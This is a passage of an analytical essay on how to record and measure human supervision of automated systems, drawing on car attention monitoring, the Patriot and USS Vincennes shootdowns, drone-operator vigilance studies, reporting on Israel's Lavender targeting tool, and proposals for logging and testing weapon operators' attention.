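That is less data than a small photograph. Adding one image a second at the resolution of Ford's road camera (120 by 160 pixels, at one byte per pixel) would bring the total to about 4.6 megabytes before compression. The main expense is likely to be making the memory survive a crash, connecting modules from different suppliers and proving to an authority that the system works. Those costs are harder to estimate, and they probably explain some of the industry's resistance to high sampling rates.

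Privacy is a better objection, because four minutes of gaze data reveal more about a person than four minutes of speed data. But Europe's approach of leaving out the date and time seems wrong, because it weakens the evidence without hiding whose car it was. Keeping a complete record and restricting access to it would make more sense.

Regulators should worry most about the objection that nobody yet knows how to measure supervision, and that a legal definition can stay in force after the science behind it is out of date. Carmakers also tend to design to whatever limit the law sets, and UNECE's 5-second limit is already looser than what Euro NCAP rewards. Regulators can revise a rule, and UNECE adopted two sets of amendments to Regulation 171 within two years of its taking effect. But those amendments mostly allowed cars to do more, and the driver's attention remained just as hard to measure.

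This is a much stronger argument against fixing a monitoring rule than against requiring a record. A law that treats a driver as attentive after a 200-millisecond glance commits everyone to that judgement. Requiring the car to store its estimate of where the driver was looking, along with the software version, doesn't depend on any particular rule being right, and researchers could use the data to find out which rules predict crashes. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to identify the approved software, so part of this requirement is already in place. The NTSB's list for American recorders would be considerably more useful if it included gaze as well as alerts.

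## Patriot crews, the USS Vincennes and drone operators: evidence on weapon supervision

Military crews supervised automated weapons for decades before drivers supervised partial automation, and two of their worst failures led to detailed inquiries. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The Patriot investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. The *Vincennes*'s systems had recorded the airliner's flight second by second, but investigators still could not explain why crew members reported that it was descending when it was climbing.

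### Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires its own missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

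In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and later a US Navy F/A-18. The shootdowns killed three aircrew, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Hawley describes how this precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker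 picked out the F/A-18 instead.

The director was evidently paying attention, since he noticed the track and responded to it. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot. A log of orders and settings could show which mode the system was in, but not whether he had forgotten it or never known. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, judging that the evidence available at the time was sufficient. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Whether the reprimand was fair depends on what the director had seen and understood in those few seconds, not just on the information the system held.

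There is even some doubt about which mode Patriot was in during the 2003 incidents. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that in some of them the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. A log should be able to show the mode and any confirmation. But a recorded confirmation would show only that someone had approved the shot, and a crew trained to accept the system's judgement might approve almost any engagement.

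### Trust, training and missing data

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. With an invented total of 2 million observations and one fatal error per million,

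2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 friendly aircraft shot down

Operators would have very little reason to doubt a system this reliable. But Patriot made only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18 percent) destroyed friendly aircraft. The system could identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong that often when it fired.

Even a crew that doubted the system had little information to check it against, and watching the screen more closely would not have supplied more. The Board found that the electronic equipment for telling friend from foe performed "very poorly", and that a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion.

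In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he worried about both a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". These are separate problems, and a camera might detect only the lack of vigilance.

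Hawley blames the Patriot crews' trust in the system largely on the Army. After 1991 it shortened training and used less experienced crews, and the remaining training was mostly rote drills. Policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

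Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the training, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the script. Those tests are useful evidence that the errors aren't limited to one crew or one night, although he doesn't say how often they occur.

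The Army has since added checks on engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that approval. He also accepts that more human control would not always be safer, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who supervise too closely.

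The Board wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Its public summary doesn't specify which data were missing, and the full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing data were from radar, communications or records of what operators did.

### What the Vincennes tapes settled

The *Vincennes* carried the Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, but got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles.

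Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's statements with the Aegis tapes. An analyst called the recorded data "as good as any data they have ever worked with". The table compares the ship's own report, sent later that day, with the tapes.

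| | Ship's report | Aegis tapes at missile launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signals | Military code 1100 and general code 6675 | General code 6760 only |

The Pentagon's first public account resembled the ship's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed it had climbed continuously and stayed inside the corridor. Crew members on a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, also remembered it climbing, but without the tapes, investigators would have had to choose between two crews' memories.

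The tapes also explained some of the errors. One supervisor remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet before it was hit, but it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as the wreckage fell. He had apparently remembered a real reading but put it at the wrong time.

The military code probably had a similar origin. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner near the airport, and for almost 90 seconds he left his equipment set to receive signals from that spot while the aircraft flew towards the ship. Investigators thought the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by atmospheric conditions, but they could not verify the source. If they were right, the equipment detected a real signal and the crew attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

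### What the tapes could not settle

The most important false report came from the tactical information coordinator, who helped track aircraft. He announced over an internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the tapes indicate that his own display would have shown it climbing. Three colleagues supported his account, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Its report relies on testimony for what the crew said to one another. A recording of the internal circuit could have shown who mentioned a descent first and who might have been repeating it.

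The report offers two main explanations. He may have confused altitude with range, or given only the range, which others heard as altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the Navy sent to advise the inquiry suggested the second explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which someone under stress distorts new information to fit what he already believes, in this case that an F-14 was attacking.

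The numbers fit the first explanation well. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, wrote that the coordinator had reported the aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who misread the range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet would see that rate, because the range drops by one for every mile the aircraft approaches. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist preferred the second explanation, but both may be right, since a man who expected an attack would have been less likely to notice that he had misread a number.

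Investigators could use the tapes to reconstruct the button presses of many operators, but not those of Rogers or two of his senior officers, because they could not extract data from that part of the display system. Crist issued a letter of censure to one of the two, Rogers's chief adviser on air threats, for passing on the reports of a descent without checking the display in front of him. The adviser's testimony supports the criticism, since he said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues, but investigators could not confirm from the tapes what he had called up on his console. The Secretary of Defense later had the letter withdrawn, as Crowe had recommended.

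Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that it alone would have settled the issue, given the other signs of a threat and the lack of time. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. No recording could show what Rogers would have decided without the last false report.

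Another officer had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the gesture doesn't show how seriously he considered the suggestion.

Rogers's large screens also could not display altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. A gaze record could have shown that he was studying the tactical picture closely, but not that it lacked the altitude he needed. The inquiry recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

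### Distracted drone operators who performed well

Unlike the overloaded *Vincennes* crew, drone operators often have too little to do. MIT News reports that crews of armed Predator drones could work shifts of up to 12 hours, mostly watching and waiting while automated systems kept the aircraft running.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a disagreement about how much automation itself causes lapses in such jobs. Hancock attributes the decline in vigilance to laboratory displays that bore people and deprive them of control, as real workplaces may not. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns an active operator into a monitor.

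Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied boredom directly by having participants supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software planned the vehicles' schedules, sometimes imperfectly, and the task needed participants' input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition.

On average, participants were distracted for almost half the session. The top performer spent most of the session either fully attentive or with divided attention. But the second-best performer scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. The second-best performer switched attention periodically, checking the task often enough to help the automation when necessary.

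The Uber operator in Tempe spent 34 percent of the trip looking down, which is close to the almost one third of the time that operators in the simulation were distracted. Timing probably explains much of the difference in outcome. An operator in the simulation could look away for a while and still catch up, but the operator in Tempe had only a few seconds to prevent the crash. A log that recorded only the share of time distracted would make the two cases look about equally bad.

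The study's abstract also reports that reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did participants' ability to keep their attention on the task. If people responded faster as their attention slipped, reaction time would be a misleading measure of attention. Responding to events that the system announces is also a different task from spotting the false missile track in Iraq. Patriot's software had classified that track as a missile, so it did not prompt the crew for help.

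In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013), each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The results suggest that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods. A military that gave every operator the same alerts could therefore disturb the operators who supervise best.

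### CSET's comparison of cars, aircraft and missiles

Kahn and colleagues compare several of these systems to explain automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They sort its causes into three levels (the user, the technical design and the organisation) and illustrate each with a case.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and use Tesla as their example. Owners may learn what the automation can do only by using it, and they may receive new features through software updates without any test or certification. If they overestimate the system, they supervise it less.

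Kahn and colleagues use Airbus and Boeing as examples of design. Airbus sets limits that stop pilots from flying the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them override the limits. Both approaches have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues argue that problems arise when a manufacturer departs from its approach or communicates it poorly. Boeing did not adequately explain new flight-control software on the 737 Max to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in 2009, the autopilot shut off and a flood of warnings made it hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. The pilots in all three crashes were highly trained, so better training for drivers or missile crews would not make up for a confusing display.

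Kahn and colleagues compare two organisations, the Army with its Patriot system and the Navy with Aegis. The two systems offer similar levels of automation, but the Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured people, and that neither approach prevented disaster.

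The Patriot half of this argument is well supported. The Aegis half is less convincing, because the *Vincennes* crew identified the aircraft as a fighter partly by trusting a reading from their own equipment, rather than simply trusting people over machines. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe wrote in 1988 that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It displayed the aircraft's climb and a code that any aircraft could use, and the crew had to interpret both.

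Their account of the first fatal Autopilot crash in the United States, in Williston, also makes the human failure look simpler than the record does. They write that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. But the NTSB could not determine what had distracted him, and the car's log shows that torque on the wheel ended every warning.

The three levels are a useful checklist, but the cases don't fit neatly into them. The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as its training, and the *Vincennes* inquiry criticised the large screens and the way Rogers had organised his team. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same two cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contribute to accidents. An operator's attention record would contain little evidence about those decisions, most of which other people had made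 long before the operator sat down.

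## What carries over from cars to recording a weapon operator's attention

A weapon console could record every click and how long each screen stayed open, and a camera like those in cars could estimate where the operator was looking. There appear to be no detailed public proposals for logging weapon operators' attention this way, so claims about what such records would establish are mostly inferences from cars and a few military cases.

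### From the steering wheel to the console

Each of the main signals in a car has a rough counterpart at a console.

| In a car | At a weapon console | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering torque | A click that confirms a target | Someone using that login approved the engagement | Whether that person had checked the evidence |
| Gaze on the road | Gaze on the display | The operator looked at that part of the screen | Whether the operator understood it, and whether it was correct |
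| Response to an alert | Time taken to acknowledge an alert | The operator noticed an alert | Whether the operator read it |
| Takeover | Veto or abort | The operator stopped the engagement | Whether stopping was right, and how carefully the operator judged the other targets |

A click on a particular target is better evidence than steering-wheel torque in one respect, because it is nearly always deliberate and marks the time of the decision, whereas a driver can rest a hand on the wheel for an hour without thinking about it. But the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which, like Patriot in automatic mode, don't need approval for each engagement. The log of such a weapon could contain no clicks whether the operator watched every engagement closely or had left the room.

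Gaze should be easier to measure at a console than in a car, because the operator sits fairly still in steady light. The computer also knows what was on the screen, so an analyst could replay the display with the operator's gaze marked on it. With an error of 4.06°, the smallest average that Cao and colleagues reported, and a screen 65 centimetres away, the estimate would be off by

65 × tan(4.06°) ≈ 4.6 centimetres

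That is good enough to show whether the operator was looking at a map or at the panel of text beside it, but not which line the operator read.

Acknowledgement times are most informative when they are very short. A 40-word warning takes about ten seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so an operator who dismisses it after half a second hasn't read it. An operator who takes ten seconds may have read it or may have been looking at something else for most of that time.

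Vetoes are the strongest evidence of the four, as takeovers are in cars, but their rate is much harder to interpret. An operator who vetoes 2 of 1,000 recommendations has caught every bad one if only those 2 were bad, but has missed at least 98 if 100 were bad.

### Twenty seconds per target

Review time, the interval between opening a case and deciding on it, is the easiest of these measures to log, and it is already part of a public dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes Lavender, an Israeli military tool that rates people in Gaza on their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers had broad approval to adopt Lavender's lists. One of his sources, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure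 the target was male. The list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the accounts because the sources were unnamed.

The Israeli military disputes this description. In a response to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It also said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully assess the reports without access to the military's systems.

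Both accounts could be partly true. One analyst might have examined the evidence for an hour before another officer spent 20 seconds on the final approval. But a statement about what analysts must do is weak evidence of what they did, just as Uber's rule against phone use did not show whether its operators followed it. A log covering everyone who handled a case would do much to settle the question, but a log of only the final approval would not.

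If the 20-second figure is accurate, nobody could have worked through a file of raw intelligence at that step. A short review time can therefore be good evidence that no thorough check took place. But an officer can open a case and then leave the desk, so a long review time is poor evidence of a thorough check.

Review time also doesn't show what the officer was checking for. Suppose that 10 percent of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake, and that 200 of those 3,700 were women. An officer who gave each target 20 seconds of full attention, but checked only the target's sex, would catch the 200 women and approve the other 3,500 mistaken targets. In this example the errors come from the procedure, and a record of the officer's attention would show no problem.

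The size of the list matters too. One pass through 37,000 names would take

at 20 seconds each: 37,000 × 20 / 3,600 ≈ 206 hours

at 10 minutes each: 37,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 6,170 hours

That is about 5 weeks or about 154 weeks of work for one person working 40 hours a week. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that such systems generate more targets in a day than people could in a year. Commanders who speed up target generation that much without adding reviewers have already decided that reviews will be short, no matter who does them.

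A minimum review time, the obvious remedy, would probably work less well than hoped. Officers given a two-minute minimum could learn to just wait two minutes, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel to satisfy the attention check.

### What a driver has that an operator may lack

A driver who doubts the car's display can look through the windscreen, but a weapon operator often sees only what the system displays. If the database has an old address, an operator who reads every field carefully will still approve an attack on the wrong building. Gaze records would therefore be of limited use without a copy of the display. Ideally, the log would also list relevant information that the system held but did not show, such as the altitude missing from the *Vincennes* captain's screens.

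The operator's judgement is also harder than the driver's. A driver who sees a stopped car in the lane knows to avoid it, but an operator has to decide whether a target is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two careful people can study the same evidence and disagree, and their gaze and clicks may be much the same even though one of them is wrong. An attention record could at most show that the operator looked at the evidence a lawful decision would need, such as a recent assessment of how many civilians were nearby.

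The operator also usually shares the decision with others. Directive 3000.09 covers people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons, and they may sit in different places and pass information by voice. An operator who never looked at the aerial images may have been properly relying on a colleague who was studying them, or each may have assumed the other was doing it. Distinguishing these cases would require records from every console, with synchronised clocks, and recordings of the voice traffic.

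Perhaps the most serious problem is the lack of feedback after a strike. When a car hits a fire truck, it is clear that the driver failed to stop, but after a strike nobody may ever find out who was in the building. NHTSA could review hundreds of Autopilot crashes and compare what drivers did with what the hazard required. A military that doesn't know which strikes were mistakes can't test whether operators with short review times make more of them, and the operators can't learn from their errors. Half an hour of flawless driving was enough to make some people on Volvo's test track trust the car too much, and a targeting system will seem flawless for years if nobody discovers its mistakes.

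### Meaningful human control on the road

Researchers have already taken the idea of meaningful human control from weapons and applied it to cars. For weapons, it means that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use to be responsible for it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) traces the term to the debate on autonomous weapons and explains how the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions. Tracking requires the system, including its human users, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Tracing requires a path from what the system does back to at least one person who properly understands it. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the conditions build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which concerns the link between a person and the mechanism that produces a decision.

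Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied tracking to driving by sorting human reasons into levels. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), which studies Tesla users, gives examples: obeying regulations is a moral reason, going home a strategic one, overtaking a tactical one and steering an operational one. If a driver wants to change lanes smoothly and the car lurches, it has failed to track a tactical reason. *CARE Drive* (2026) uses the same levels to evaluate AI models that make driving decisions.

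Other researchers, including Heikoop and Calvert, have worked on frameworks for analysing how much control drivers of automated cars really have. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of what people did in a driving simulator with questionnaires about how they experienced it. The participants faced dangerous overtaking manoeuvres in a car that controlled its own speed and some of the steering. Using questionnaires as well is sensible because behaviour alone reveals little about what people understand, but weapon operators can't fill one in during an air attack.

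An attention log would mainly help with tracing, since it could identify who approved an engagement and what that person had looked at. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for more than identification. In the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, a log would have identified the tactical director without showing that he understood what his order would do.

The attention log matters less for tracking. An attentive operator with a veto can make up for weapon software that can't recognise a school, but only if the school is on the display and there is time to act. If the operator had three seconds and no map, even a perfect gaze record would not be evidence of control.

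### What the rules mean by "traceable"

Directive 3000.09 lists "traceable" among its principles for military AI. This principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the methods, data sources and design documents to be open to audit. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. The directive doesn't mention recording an operator's attention. An earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), called on designers to give operators "traceable feedback on system status". The 2023 version changed "traceable" to "transparent", and transparent feedback helps an operator in the moment but doesn't necessarily leave a record for anyone else.

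The directive may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, and a week later US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns that a rapid revision could curtail human judgement over the use of force. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the department has issued it.

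A US Senate bill comes closer to a logging requirement. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The selection records would help explain why the machine proposed a target, but not why a person accepted it. The repository is the only part of the bill that might start to supply the missing feedback. It could be more useful than the selection records for studying operators, provided the military counted a veto that prevented a mistaken strike as a near miss.

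An earlier draft of the UN text on autonomous weapons called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Drafters deleted that wording, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for it to be restored. Some participants in the consultation also objected to the deletion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By August, the text again required traceability, this time of how the weapon operates and functions, in a paragraph cited by the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war.

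It is unclear whether that paragraph survived in the weakened report that the expert group adopted in September. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at the November conference, after Russia refused the word "negotiate", states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content is unclear and whose legal status is unsettled. So the talks have produced no binding rule on traceability.

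Even a strong rule might not have covered the systems in the Gaza dispute. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A tool that recommends targets for an officer to approve would probably not fit that description, although a record of supervision should capture the officer's 20 seconds of review.

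### Two operators and one record

Suppose a future console logs everything in the mapping above. Two operators review the same invented case, in which software recommends attacking a building, and their logs are identical.

| Seconds after opening the case | Logged event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | Gaze on the aerial image |
| 9 to 27 | Gaze on the intelligence reports |
| 27 | Warning appears: the civilian assessment is six hours old |
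| 31 | Operator acknowledges the warning |
| 31 to 44 | Gaze on the civilian assessment |
| 45 | Operator confirms the target |

Operator A compares the dates on the reports, checks that they come from separate sources, and considers whether six hours is too long at that time of day. Operator B looks at the same panels for the same length of time while thinking about the end of the shift, and confirms because the last 300 recommendations seemed fine. A reviewer who had both logs, and even video of both faces, could not tell which operator had used judgement and which had acted out of habit.

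If the recommendation is correct, the outcome is the same too. The two operators would act differently only if something was wrong with the case. If both reports had come from a single informant, A would have refused to confirm and B would have gone ahead. Requiring a written reason for each approval might distinguish them until B found a sentence that fits every case and started pasting it in. Giving both operators a flawed case would be more reliable.

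### Inserted test cases

Airports already test the people who watch X-ray screens, using a technique called threat image projection. Every so often, software adds a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag. The screener flags the bag or lets it through. The machine then reveals that the threat was artificial and logs whether the screener found it, so there is no need to guess from where the screener was looking.

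A targeting console could insert invented cases in the same way. Some would contain a flaw that a proper check should reveal, such as an outdated address or two reports from one source, and others would be sound. Rejecting a flawed case is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The two rates give an estimate of sensitivity, the same d′ that vigilance researchers use:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

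The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the operator rejects flawed and sound cases equally often, and so can't tell them apart. Here are invented results for the two operators above and two colleagues, who each reviewed 50 flawed cases and 200 sound ones.

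| Operator | Flawed cases rejected | Sound cases rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 |
| B | 1 (2%) | 4 (2%) | −2.05 + 2.05 = 0 |
| C | 45 (90%) | 120 (60%) | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 |
| D | 10 (20%) | 4 (2%) | −0.84 + 2.05 = 1.21 |

A and B had identical logs, but their scores are now very far apart. False alarms matter as well, since C catches as many flawed cases as A, but partly by rejecting most of the sound ones. However, a military would be making a mistake if it used d′ alone as a pass mark, because D scores slightly higher than C but approves 80 percent of the flawed targets, while C approves 10 percent. D is clearly the more dangerous of the two for planned attacks on buildings, but C might be more dangerous for defence against incoming missiles, because C could let a real missile through.

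The airport method needs sound test cases added to the flawed ones before it can be used here. Screeners' false alarms are easy to count on real bags because someone can open the bag, but a target can't be checked that way. The sound cases therefore have to be invented too, or at least very well verified, which makes testing slow. If an operator reviews 40 cases a shift and one in 20 is a test, 250 tests take 125 shifts, or about six months. Stopping early leaves the operator's hit rate uncertain. An operator who catches 9 of 10 flawed cases could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent. Pooling 25 operators gives 250 results in five shifts, so the method is much better suited to judging a unit's training or a new display than to judging one person quickly.

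Test cases might also improve supervision directly. Like the variable reliability in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, regular flawed cases would give operators a reason to keep looking. But their scores would then measure how well they supervise with the tests running, so a unit that switched the tests off in wartime could not assume the same performance.

### Objections

Invented cases have to look real, which is harder for intelligence files than for baggage screening. A stored image of a gun looks much like a real one, but a fabricated file may lack the small inconsistencies of genuine reports or contain a flaw so neat that it stands out. If operators learn to recognise the tests, they can be careful only with those, and their scores will rise without any improvement in supervision. Fresh cases based on real past errors would help, but a military that seldom finds out about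 its errors will have few to draw on.

Tests could also be dangerous. An approved test case must never reach a real weapon, so the system needs an extra safeguard between the console and the launcher, and that safeguard could fail and block a real engagement. An operator could also mistake a real case for a test. This is a bigger danger in air defence than in planned targeting, because an operator who suspects that a missile track is a test might hesitate for the few seconds that matter. Air defence tests should therefore take place in a simulator or when the launchers can't fire.

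Operators would have good reason to dislike being watched. A camera that records their eyes for a whole shift can reveal illness, exhaustion and distress, and commanders could use the recordings to punish people for looking bored. An operator who expects punishment for a missed test will look for ways to recognise tests, and may stop reporting real mistakes. Limiting individual results to training, and opening the full record only after a suspected unlawful strike, would remove some of this pressure. It would also create a worse version of the problem in the Benavides case, because the military would hold the evidence about its own conduct and could classify it.

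The most serious objection is that attention logs can give false assurance. Officials who can show that operators looked at the evidence in 98 percent of strikes may find it easier to approve a faster pace or a weaker veto than officials with no figures. After a wrongful strike, the same log could make the operator who clicked seem solely responsible, even if the display was missing a school and the list was too long to check. Both uses are easier if the console stores the label "engaged" than if it stores the raw gaze data, the display and the time available, with no verdict attached. Publishing how often operators catch flawed cases also makes such misuse harder. An army would struggle to claim that its people were in control if it reported that they viewed the evidence in 98 percent of strikes but caught only 20 percent of flawed cases.
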